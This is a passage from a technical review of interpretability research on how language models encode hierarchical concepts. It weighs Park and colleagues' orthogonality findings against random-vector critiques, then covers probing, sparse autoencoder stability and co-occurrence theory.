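Park and colleagues built the word lists from WordNet. For each sense, they collected the words belonging to it or to any sense below it, then added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept senses with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, which together make up the 957 concepts in their earlier workshop version. The method covers only words that are single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method therefore can't represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player.

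### The predicted angles and shapes

The central prediction is that the difference between a child's vector and its parent's vector is orthogonal to the parent's vector:

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

The difference v_bird − v_animal is the direction that makes birds more likely relative to other animals. By definition, adding v_animal must not change the proportion of birds among the animals, so this difference must be orthogonal to v_animal. The bird vector is the animal vector plus this orthogonal part, so it is not orthogonal to the animal vector. For example, v_animal could be (2, 0, 0), v_bird (2, 1, 0) and v_fish (2, 0, 1). The cosine between v_bird and v_fish is then 0.8, because they share the animal part.

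A model could violate this prediction. Suppose half the animal words are mammals, centred on (3, 1), and half are fish, centred on (1, −1). With plain averages, the animal vector is (2, 0), and the differences from it are (1, 1) for mammals and (−1, −1) for fish. Their cosines with the animal vector are 0.71 and −0.71. Adding the animal vector would then favour mammals over fish, even though both are equally animals.

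Similar reasoning gives three more relations. The difference between two siblings, such as bird and mammal, is orthogonal to their parent. It is also orthogonal to the difference between the parent and another category at the parent's level, such as animal and plant. Successive steps down the tree, such as organism to animal and animal to bird, are orthogonal to each other.

A concept with several values, such as mammal, bird, fish and reptile, corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the vectors for those values. If the model can produce every possible mix of probabilities for the values, the polytope is a simplex, which is a triangle for three values and a tetrahedron for four. The vectors for three values can't lie on one line, because moving along that line to make one value more likely would also change the ratio of the other two.

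### Results on Gemma and LLaMA-3

For the noun categories in Gemma, the cosine between each parent vector and the difference between the child and parent vectors was close to 0, as predicted, but only with whitening. The results were largely the same for LLaMA-3 and for the verb categories.

Park and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the difference between two concept vectors, scaled to a standard length, to a hidden state. The values below are average changes in the logarithm of the probability ratio of two words, taken over all pairs of words from the two categories, with standard deviations.

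| Difference added | Change between those two categories | Subordinate pair | Change between the subordinate pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average for mammals and reptiles barely changes, but the odds for an individual pair of words typically shift up or down by a factor of about three.

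Park and colleagues call this an intervention, but they didn't need to run the model to compute the whole table, because adding a vector to the final hidden state changes the log ratio of two words' probabilities by the dot product of that vector with the difference between their word vectors, whatever the prompt. They also estimated the concept vectors from all the words in each category, including those they then tested. The table therefore shows that the fitted vectors separate the words used to fit them, but not that earlier layers steer the output in this way. The whitening method works only for the final layer, and Park and colleagues leave the geometry of earlier layers open.

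### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post for the ICLR 2025 blog track, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that these patterns appear almost everywhere. They ran the original code on two new sets of words: emotion words grouped under headings such as joy, sadness and anger, and nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories also formed simplices, and plots of both sets showed the same apparent right angles as the animal plots. The plots looked the same when they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random, untrained ones.

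They attribute this to whitening and to the number of dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random vectors of length 1 in n dimensions is a sum of n products, each as likely to be negative as positive. Each product has a variance of about 1/n², so the cosine has a variance of 1/n and typically differs from 0 by about 1/√n. For Gemma-2B, with n = 2,048, that is 0.022, which puts about 95% of random pairs within 2.5 degrees of a right angle.

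The simplices are just as easy to get. Any three vectors form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. Commenting on an earlier, shorter version of the post, Park, the paper's first author, had replied that the theory also predicts that the words of each category should gather at its corner of the simplex, though he acknowledged that they were slightly dispersed in practice. But even perfect clustering would mean little if researchers plotted the same words they had used to fit the vectors, as Park and colleagues did in their pictures. Finding a vector that has the same dot product with 100 words means solving 100 equations in 2,048 unknowns, which is possible for any 100 words whose vectors are linearly independent, however unrelated the words are.

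A reader of the longer post raised a similar problem with the plot of mammals and animals. Mammal words are also on the animal list, so they help set both axes and would appear in the corner for "mammal and animal" even if the lists were arbitrary.

The emotion plot is less convincing as a counterexample. Golechha and colleagues expected joy words to have negative projections onto sadness because the two are opposites, but the projections clustered around zero. The theory doesn't require opposites to point in opposite directions, since a context such as "She was overcome with" makes words for both more likely. Park also objected that the plot in the earlier version didn't use a vector for joy. When he estimated one from their word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The cosine between the sadness vector and the difference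 between the sadness and joy vectors was 0.68, so those two aren't orthogonal. This doesn't establish much, because the cosine would be 0.71 even if the sadness and joy vectors were unrelated and equal in length.

The same arithmetic shows that the explanation from high dimensions is incomplete. If a parent and child had unrelated vectors of equal length, the child's difference from the parent would have a cosine of about −0.71 with the parent, far from the predicted 0. Random vectors are nearly orthogonal to one another, but that doesn't make the difference between two of them orthogonal to either one. A made-up hierarchy satisfies the prediction because the child's words are also on the parent's list.

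### Six tokens and a made-up category

Golechha and colleagues demonstrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in six dimensions. They assume that whitening has placed the six token vectors at right angles to each other, and each vector can have length 1. They invent the categories "blegg", which contains a, b and c, and "rube", which contains d, e and f. Token a is also the only member of "lant", a subcategory of blegg.

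Their post uses the sum of a category's tokens as its vector, and with that choice the first relation fails:

(a + b + c) · (a − (a + b + c)) = 1 − 3 = −2

The average works, and it is also closer to the estimator that Park and colleagues used. With v_blegg = (a + b + c)/3 and v_lant = a,

v_blegg · v_lant = 1/3  and  v_blegg · v_blegg = 3/9 = 1/3

so v_blegg · (v_lant − v_blegg) = 0. Strictly speaking, whitening also subtracts the average of all six vectors, and the results can't all be at right angles because they sum to zero. But this lowers every dot product by the same 1/6, which cancels when one is subtracted from another.

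The result holds for any invented grouping. If the parent has N tokens and the child's tokens are among them, both dot products equal 1/N. In an appendix, Park and colleagues show that the same result holds approximately for random vectors. Their example child category contains "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and the parent adds "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The result is also approximate for Gemma, because 256,000 tokens can't all be at right angles in 2,048 dimensions.

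In his reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and pointed to several added in a revised version of the paper. One of these, a shuffled-parent control, replaces each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. The cosines were then far from 0, and Park concluded that high-dimensional space alone did not explain the right angles.

The six-token example shows why this control can't settle the dispute. Suppose we give "lant" the wrong parent, the "rube" category {d, e, f}. The rube vector has length 1/√3, the difference v_lant − v_rube has length 2/√3, and their dot product is −1/3. The cosine is therefore −0.5, compared with 0 for the right parent. The two parents get different scores even though both categories are arbitrary, and the only reason is that token a is on the blegg list and not on the rube list.

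If the child has j tokens and an unrelated parent has k, and all the token vectors are at right angles to each other, the cosine is −√(j/(j + k)), or about −0.71 when j = k. A shuffled-parent control will therefore give a large negative cosine for almost any hierarchy, including a nonsensical one. The control rules out the claim that every difference between two concept vectors is orthogonal to every concept vector, but it can't show that a hierarchy reflects meaning.

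### Shuffled word vectors

Shuffling the word vectors is a better control. Park and colleagues randomly reassigned the unembedding vectors among the words but didn't change the word lists, so the category "bird" kept its size and its place under "animal" but received the vectors of arbitrary tokens. With all the words included, the right angles remained after the shuffling, as expected from the six-token example, so the WordNet hierarchy did no better on this test than a hierarchy of random words.

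They then broke the nesting by drawing a separate random 70% of the words for each category. The cosines stayed near 0 with the real word vectors but fell to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

The value of −0.2 makes sense if we count the words. About 70% of the words in the bird sample are also in the animal sample. These words helped to fit the animal vector, so their projections onto it average about 1. Let t be the average projection of the other 30%. The birds as a whole then average 0.7 + 0.3t, which falls short of 1 by 0.3(1 − t). If we treat the bird vector as the average of its words, the cosine in question is

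−0.3 (1 − t) × |v_animal| / |v_bird − v_animal|

With shuffled vectors, the animal vector can't predict anything about a word it wasn't fitted on, so t is about 0. If the difference is one and a half times as long as the animal vector, the cosine is then −0.2. With real vectors, the cosine stays near 0 only if t is close to 1, which means the animal vector gives nearly the right projection for birds it was never fitted on. The split therefore shows that the real word vectors can be used to predict missing members, and the right angle is a consequence of this.

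### Predicting the missing members

A direct test of meaning should therefore fit the concept vector on some members of a category and check whether it distinguishes the remaining members from other words. The control repeats this with random categories of equal size. The members of a random category are unrelated, so a vector fitted on "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" shouldn't help predict that "cactus" is in the category and "teacup" isn't.

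Park and colleagues ran this test, and their category vectors passed. For each noun category, they fitted the vector on 70% of the words and projected the remaining 30% onto it. For most categories, the projections of these held-out words averaged near 1, while those of random words were near 0. After the word vectors were shuffled, the projections of the held-out words also fell to around 0. Park notes that shuffling is equivalent to using random concepts with the same set inclusions, so it provides the comparison the objection calls for. Golechha and colleagues' nonsense categories resemble real ones in the pictures, but the shuffled categories fail when tested on words not used in the fitting.

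A weakness of the test is that Park and colleagues added plurals and capitalised forms before they split the words, and they describe no step that kept the forms of a word together. If "dog", "dogs", "Dog" and "Dogs" are all in the vocabulary and a random split leaves out "dogs", there is a 97% chance that at least one of the other three forms is in the training set. A vector fitted to "dog" might then match "dogs" without containing anything about animals in general. Shuffling doesn't control for this because it also separates "dog" from "dogs". A stricter version would keep all the forms of a word together, both when splitting and when shuffling.

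The comparison with random words may also be too easy. Gemma's vocabulary includes word fragments, punctuation and words from many languages, so a vector for "bird" could separate missing birds from random tokens just by detecting common English nouns. Comparing the missing birds with fish and mammals, or drawing the random categories from the nouns in WordNet, would be more informative.

Comparing sibling categories avoids the problem with plurals. "Bird" and "mammal" have largely separate word lists, so a word and its plural normally fall in the same category and can't make the two categories' vectors similar. Where the lists overlap because a word has several senses, shuffling preserves the overlap. Park and colleagues found that with the real word vectors, categories close together in WordNet had similar concept vectors, siblings included. After shuffling, parents and children still had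 similar vectors because they shared words, but siblings' vectors were nearly orthogonal. Nested lists therefore can't explain why siblings are similar. Park and colleagues judge the match with WordNet by eye, from heatmaps. RSA would measure the match, and repeating the calculation with a shuffled taxonomy would show how high a score could arise by chance.

The missing words and the sibling similarities are good evidence that Gemma's word vectors reflect WordNet categories. The evidence that the right angles are a separate finding is weaker. When the concept vectors are plain averages and a parent's words are divided completely among its children, the dot products of the parent vector with each child's difference from it always average to zero, weighted by the number of words. In the earlier example, they were 2 for mammals and −2 for fish. Only the spread around zero can be evidence for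 or against the theory, and in 2,048 dimensions we would expect a small spread unless some kinds of animal were systematically more "animal" than others. Nava and Wyart likewise conclude that the hierarchical geometry is real and robust but needn't come from exactly orthogonal concept directions.

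## Extracting categories with trained probes and with unlabelled features

Hidden states exist after every layer and for phrases of any length, unlike the word vectors that Park and colleagues used. Researchers get categories from hidden states either by supplying an ontology and fitting a map to it, or by running a method that needs no labels and then trying to name the groups it produces.

### A linear map from child to parent

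In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues supplied five hierarchies, covering places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Every item has one parent, as Osaka has Japan. In a context such as "Osaka is part of", they took the hidden state s at the last token of "Osaka". They represented the parent by o, the average hidden state over the tokens of "Japan" at a later layer. They then approximated the model's own step from one to the other with a linear map:

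o ≈ W s + b

The matrix W records how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, averaged over the training examples. W is therefore derived from the model's computation rather than fitted to labels, as a probe's weights are. Each domain and each level of the hierarchy has its own W. Running the map backwards turns a parent's vector into a concept vector. The method assigns each child to the parent whose concept vector has the largest dot product with the child's hidden state.

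Sakata and colleagues split each hierarchy near the top. For places, they estimated the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa, so memorising which cities are in France would not help. The table shows the share of parents identified correctly for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over levels.

| Domain | Linear map | Support vector machine | Average of the children |
|---|---|---|---|
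| Places | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

A support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, cannot predict a parent that is missing from its training data, so Sakata and colleagues trained it on some of the test data, and it still did worse. Both baselines are alternative ways of finding concept vectors, so they don't show what a scrambled hierarchy would score.

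Before the experiment, Sakata and colleagues removed every item that the model failed to categorise correctly in a multiple-choice test. The results therefore concern categories the model can already express in its answers, and can't show that its hidden states contain others.

The recovered parents can also contradict each other across levels of the hierarchy, because each level has its own map. The method placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next, although India isn't in Eastern Asia. For "dolphin", the predicted chain ran from Cetacea to fish.

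Sakata and colleagues also compared the overall shapes of the five sets of concept vectors, using a topological method that doesn't require matching individual points. The average distance between two hierarchies was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchy and a set of nouns from other texts, such as film reviews. They conclude that the model organises all five domains in a similar way. But the concept vectors had all been passed through an inverted map and rescaled to length 1, while the nouns' vectors were plain hidden states. This shared processing could make the concept vectors resemble one another. A hierarchy with scrambled parents, processed in the same way, would be a fairer comparison.

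### Probes for depth and distance

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, tested trees that a model could not have learned in training. Each prompt showed a small binary tree with randomly numbered nodes and asked for the shortest path from one node to another, sometimes by way of a third. The probes' inputs were the hidden states at the node numbers in the model's final answer, reduced to the ten directions with the most variance. The distance probe is a matrix B, trained so that for nodes i and j

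‖B x_i − B x_j‖ ≈ the number of edges between i and j

where x_i and x_j are the reduced hidden states. The depth probe is a linear regression that predicts how far a node is from the root. As a control baseline, Dawes and colleagues repeated the measurement after shuffling the nodes of the tree.

In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, both probes had lower errors and higher correlations than the shuffled baseline on held-out examples. They did best around layers 25 to 35, and did better when the model's answer was correct. When Dawes and colleagues used deeper trees, the distance probe still worked well, but the depth probe's correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.3. On worked solutions to school maths problems, where another language model had labelled which steps depended on which, the best correlations were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth.

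The random numbering prevents a probe from succeeding by memorising that node 5 is the root. It also means that the tree comes from the prompt rather than the model's ontology. The experiment is evidence that hidden states can encode a hierarchy that a linear map can recover, but not that the model has one for birds and fish.

The distance result may not require the model to represent a tree. In half the examples the answer is a single shortest path, and any two nodes on such a path are as many edges apart in the tree as they are steps apart in the answer. A hidden state that encoded only position in the answer would therefore predict those distances perfectly. Shuffling the nodes destroys the link with both position and the tree, so comparing against that baseline can't distinguish the two explanations. Position would also explain why distance carried over to deeper trees better than depth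 did.

### Attributes as half-spaces

Xiong's lattice hypothesis builds categories from attributes. It draws on formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics in which a concept pairs a set of objects with a set of attributes. The objects are exactly those that have all the attributes, and the attributes are exactly those that all the objects share.

| | Has a backbone | Flies | Lays eggs |
|---|---|---|---|
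| Owl | yes | yes | yes |
| Bat | yes | yes | no |
| Trout | yes | no | yes |

This table contains four concepts:

- {owl, bat, trout} with {backbone}
- {owl, bat} with {backbone, flies}
- {owl, trout} with {backbone, lays eggs}
- {owl} with all three attributes

The set {bat} isn't a concept, because the owl also has a backbone and flies. The four concepts form a diamond, with the owl below both the flyers and the egg-layers. A tree can't represent this, because each node has only one parent. In a lattice, any two concepts have a meet, the largest concept contained in both, and a join, the smallest concept that contains both. Here the meet of the flyers and the egg-layers is {owl}, and their join is all three animals.

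In the geometric version, each attribute is a direction with a threshold, and the objects that have the attribute lie in a half-space, on one side of a flat boundary. For example, the owl could be at (1, 1), the bat at (1, −1) and the trout at (−1, 1). Flyers are then the points whose first coordinate is at least 0, egg-layers are those whose second coordinate is at least 0, and animals with backbones are those whose coordinates add up to at least −1. A chair at (−1, −1) would have none of these attributes. A meet is the region where half-spaces overlap, so the animals that both fly and lay eggs are in the upper right quarter, which contains only the owl.

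Xiong represented each WordNet concept by its final-layer hidden states, averaged over tokens and synonyms, and used GPT-4o's table of attributes as the training target. For each attribute, Xiong used linear discriminant analysis to find the direction that best separates concepts with the attribute from those without it, and set the threshold halfway between the two groups' average projections.

The F1 score for predicting attributes of animals with Llama 3.1 8B was 82.5%. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases found. A baseline built from simple averages reached 63.7%, and a random baseline reached 45.3%. Scores were lower for abstract domains, at 71.5% for events and 75.0% for cognition.

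Xiong also proves that the recovered attributes form a complete lattice, but in formal concept analysis every table of objects and attributes produces a lattice, even one filled in at random, so this is no evidence about the model. The evidence is how well the model's table matches the reference table. Small errors in a table can change the lattice a great deal. If the method wrongly marked trout as flying, one of the nine entries above would be wrong, but only two of the four concepts would remain: all three animals, and {owl, trout}.

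To predict which concepts fall under which, Xiong doesn't use the lattice directly. Each concept gets a profile π, the list of its projections onto the attribute directions, rescaled to length 1. The score for "A is a kind of B" is

Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m))

where both sums run over the attributes m, φ(x) = log(1 + eˣ) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is a weighted average of how strongly A has each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are strong in B.

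Suppose "owl" has the profile (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and "vertebrate" has (1, 0, 0). "An owl is a vertebrate" scores 0.64 and the reverse scores 0.58, so the correct statement scores higher. But because the owl's profile is flat, it scores 0.64 against every proposed parent, including one whose members lack backbones. Real profiles are less even, but the score still favours concepts with many attributes, whether or not the proposed parent requires them. Even so, on WordNet's animals the score reached an F1 of 77.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 66.7% for averages and 47.3% for the random baseline.

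### Whether a probe finds the categories or learns them

A probe that classifies words correctly may have learned the ontology from its training labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe can label "walk" as a verb by memorising the word, without reading anything about its role in the sentence. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced a random-label baseline to measure this, the control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), with parts of speech as their main example. Each word keeps its random label wherever it appears, and the same words occur in the training and test sets, so a probe that memorises words will do well on the control task too. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

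Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy on parts of speech. This is one reason most later work uses linear probes. Barez and colleagues say that low selectivity leaves open what the probe has used. It doesn't show that the property is absent from the hidden states.

Control tasks rely on the assumption that hidden states contain nothing about the random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real parts of speech. By this measure it was the least selective probe tested, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. Each random label depends only on the word's identity, which hidden states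 usually do record.

Recent studies often use shuffling to test whether a probe relies on a shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a worked solution into another run will rescue the answer. States from early in the solution rescue it more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average AUC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, so they were using more than position. An equivalent check for H-Probes would compare pairs of nodes that are equally far apart in the answer but not in the tree. The paths that pass through a third node could provide such pairs.

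Studies of word categories can avoid memorisation by testing the probe on words it has never seen, where random labels would give a score near chance. But a probe may pass this test on a category the model doesn't have. Suppose the hidden states of the four kinds in the organism tree cluster around these points:

| Kind | Position |
|---|---|
| Bird | (1, 1, 1) |
| Fish | (1, −1, −1) |
| Flower | (−1, 1, −1) |
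| Tree | (−1, −1, 1) |

The sign of the first coordinate separates animals from plants, the sign of the second separates birds and flowers from fish and trees, and the sign of the third separates birds and trees from fish and flowers. A probe can learn all three divisions equally well and apply them to new words, because a new bird will be near the other birds. Only the first division is in the taxonomy, but the geometry doesn't distinguish it from the other two, since the four points are all the same distance apart. A better control would regroup whole categories, for example by putting birds with flowers, instead of giving random labels to individual words.

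Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, found that a probe could identify relation types that were barely reflected in the distances between BERT's hidden states. He gave BERT 3,600 pairs of concepts related by taxonomy (dog and animal), part and whole (wheel and car) or function (stove and cooking). A linear probe identified the type of relation in 79% of new pairs, while a probe trained on shuffled labels was right about a third of the time, as expected by chance. Yet an RSA comparison between the hidden states and the three relation types gave a correlation of only 0.04. After BERT was trained further on the classification task, the accuracy rose to 90% and the correlation to 0.77.

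Gawin concludes that the original BERT lacked abstract categories of relation. The low correlation does not fully support this conclusion, because topic and other features may dominate the distances, as the easy feature did in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

### Categories from clusters and sparse autoencoders

Clustering needs no labels. A hierarchical method starts with every hidden state in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree. The researcher still has to decide where to cut the tree into categories. A cut near the bottom might separate owls from robins, while one near the top might separate only living things from objects.

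Clustering usually puts each hidden state in one group, but an owl is a bird, a predator and a nocturnal animal. A sparse autoencoder can represent it as several features at once. For a hidden state h, it computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)  and  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The entries of z are the features' activations, and σ here is a function that sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, so ĥ is a sum of the active features' directions, weighted by their activations, plus a constant. Training adjusts the matrices to make ĥ close to h, often with a penalty on the size of the activations. The TopK version instead keeps only the k largest activations. Training uses no animal labels or WordNet data, so any match with human categories comes from the hidden states or from the preference for few active features.

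That preference can distort a hierarchy. Let a be the direction for "animal" and b the extra direction for "bird", both of length 1 and at right angles, so that a bird's hidden state is a + b. An autoencoder could represent it with an animal feature and a bird feature, each with activation 1, for a total of 2. It could also learn one feature that points along a + b and represent the bird with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. The second option reconstructs the hidden state equally well at a lower penalty, but the animal feature is then inactive for birds. Researchers call this feature absorption. Anyone who took the features as the model's categories would conclude that the model doesn't represent birds as animals.

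Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, studied how such features are arranged. They used a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with about 41 active at a time. They grouped features that tended to be active in the same 256-token stretches of text, without using the features' directions. With two groups, the features for code and mathematics separated from those for English text. With three, the English features split into one group for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

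These groups also tended to occupy different regions of the space. The match between the groups and a second grouping based only on direction was 954 standard deviations above the match with shuffled labels. A classifier that predicted a feature's group from its direction beat one given random directions by 74 standard deviations. Differences this large rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the two groupings agree. The groups correspond to kinds of document rather than kinds of thing, so they provide little evidence about hypernymy.

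On a smaller scale, Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" would match the step from "king" to "queen". They found mostly noise among the autoencoder's features. They then examined the model's early hidden states and found that irrelevant properties were hiding the pattern. For example, "Switzerland" is a much longer word than "Austria", which distorted the relation between countries and capitals. Removing these properties with linear discriminant analysis made the parallelograms much clearer. But that analysis requires labels for which pairs share a relation, so the clearest result depended on information supplied in advance.

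### How the features change with size and starting point

Researchers choose how many features a dictionary has, and this choice affects which categories appear. A small dictionary may have one feature for birds, while a larger one has separate features for songbirds, birds of prey and poultry, a pattern called feature splitting. This would be harmless if larger dictionaries only divided the same categories more finely, until they reached a complete list of basic concepts.

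Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, argue against this. By stitching together dictionaries of different sizes, they showed that the dictionaries were incomplete. They then trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first and found that the features of a large dictionary often broke down into combinations of features from a smaller one, so they weren't basic units either. They suggest choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. The number of categories found in a model's implicit ontology, and whether "songbird" is one of them, therefore depend on the size chosen.

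Features also depend on the random numbers that training starts from. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B that differed only in these starting numbers shared about 30% of their features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another autoencoder if that autoencoder had a feature whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but many features reappeared in almost all of them and a smaller group in almost none.

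A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows matched features to differ in direction by up to about 46 degrees. However, Lim and colleagues found that matched features in their own autoencoders were active on nearly the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 in two of their three settings. The median correlation for the second-best match was at most 0.03.

The features that reappeared were more useful for describing categories. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. Explanations for stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings. Removing stable features also harmed the model's next-token predictions more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were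 active less often. The researchers report the same contrast across models, layers and dictionary sizes.

Together, though, unstable features span a region that recurs from run to run. Each run divides that region differently, just as the same map can be drawn with axes running north and east or north-east and north-west. If a category belongs to such a region, the region may be a property of the model while the category's boundaries are an accident of training the autoencoder.

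Stability also depends on how many features can be active at once. Lim and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on a small model, Pythia-70m, from three starting points and counted the features that reappeared in all three runs. The share was 64.2% with 64 active features, 55.7% with 128 and 3.4% with 256. With 256, most features were rarely active, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable. The model's hidden states have 512 dimensions, so with 256 active features there are many ways to build the same state.

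Unexpectedly, features with many close neighbours in the dictionary were more likely to reappear across runs than isolated ones. This property alone predicted stability with an AUC of 0.816. Checking it takes little compute and can flag isolated features that may not be among the model's categories. However, every run used the same training data in the same order, which probably made the runs more alike.

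### Missing categories and missing names

A researcher who supplies the labels will miss any category that only the model has. Xiong cites Dalvi and colleagues (2022), who argue that language models develop concepts outside existing ontologies. The attributes in Xiong's own test came from GPT-4o, so a high score partly reflects agreement between two language models with overlapping training text.

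Researchers can choose the categories for their probes and still test how the model relates them. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained a separate probe for each of six moral categories and compared the directions of their weights. The average cosine was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the moral categories had something in common. The psychological theory behind the categories predicts two clusters: care, fairness and liberty, which protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity, which hold groups together. The directions didn't show this division, and their most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which belong to different clusters. But there are only ten ways to split six categories into two sets of three, so even a perfect match with the theory could not have reached the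 usual threshold for statistical significance.

Unlabelled features avoid fixed categories but have to be named, and a plausible name is weak evidence that the model has learned the category. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues (2025), who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Automatic methods still produced plausible explanations for the features, although those models had learned nothing about the world. A stricter test is to predict, from the name alone, when the feature will be active on new text. When Gerasimov and colleagues ran a test of this kind, 4.5 times as many stable features as unstable ones got a perfect score.

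## Whether the hierarchy comes from word statistics

A taxonomy could appear in a model's word vectors simply because of which words occur together in the training text. Nava and Wyart observe that words close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text, so "tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism". They prove that if co-occurrence depends only on distance in the taxonomy, and falls as distance grows, word vectors built from co-occurrence will separate the broadest branches first and then finer and finer ones.

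### From co-occurrence to word vectors

Let P_ij be the share of nearby word pairs in a corpus that consist of words i and j, and P_i the overall share of word i. If the two words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. Nava and Wyart measure the departure from this with

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

which is 0 when two words co-occur as often as chance predicts and can't exceed 2. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. They then sampled 5,000 pairs of word senses at each distance in WordNet, from zero to six steps. The average of M fell roughly exponentially with the number of steps d, and their fitted curve was

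f(d) = 1.967 e^(−1.235 d)

The table applies this curve to the organism tree. The last column gives each value as a ratio to chance, (2 + M)/(2 − M).

| Steps apart | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | bird, animal | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | bird, plant | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | bird, flower | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

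The decline persisted when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose nearest shared category was at the same depth, so how specific that category is does not by itself explain the decline. The curve describes averages, and the theory treats the scatter of individual pairs around it as noise.

Word2vec, an algorithm from 2013, learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work showing that training word2vec is approximately equivalent to finding vectors whose dot products match M. These vectors can be built from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by M, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue λ. Word i's coordinate along eigenvector φ is √λ φ(i), so the eigenvectors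 with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the differences between word vectors.

### The two theorems

Nava and Wyart consider a tree in which every word above the bottom level has two children, with L levels below the root. They assume M_ij = f(dist(i, j)), where dist counts the steps between two words. Their first theorem states that the eigenvectors of M can then be chosen so that each has one of two forms:

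- A depth eigenvector gives the same value to all words on the same level: v = Σ c_ℓ φ_ℓ, where φ_ℓ picks out the words on level ℓ.
- A split eigenvector belongs to a single word u and is zero outside the subtree below u: v = Σ a_r ψ_{u,r}, where ψ_{u,r} is positive for words r steps below u on one side and negative for those on the other.

The proof relies on symmetry. Any word outside the subtree below u is equally far from each word in u's left branch and that word's counterpart in the right branch. The two counterparts have opposite values, so their contributions cancel and the split stays confined to its own subtree.

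The second theorem puts the eigenvectors in order, assuming that f is positive and decreasing. The largest eigenvalue belongs to a depth eigenvector with only positive values. Each word's leading split eigenvector has one sign throughout one branch and the opposite sign throughout the other. If λ^(h) is the leading eigenvalue for a split with h levels below it, then

λ^(L) ≥ λ^(L−1) ≥ … ≥ λ^(1)

The matrix that determines a small subtree's splits is a corner of the matrix for a larger subtree that contains it, and adding rows and columns to a symmetric matrix can't lower its largest eigenvalue. So broad splits account for at least as much variance as fine ones.

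The first theorem holds for any function of tree distance, even one that doesn't decay. The explanation therefore relies mostly on the empirical claim that tree distance governs co-occurrence. The results extend to trees with three or more children per word if all words on a level have the same number of children. WordNet's branches are irregular, so the theory approximates real taxonomies.

### The organism tree worked out

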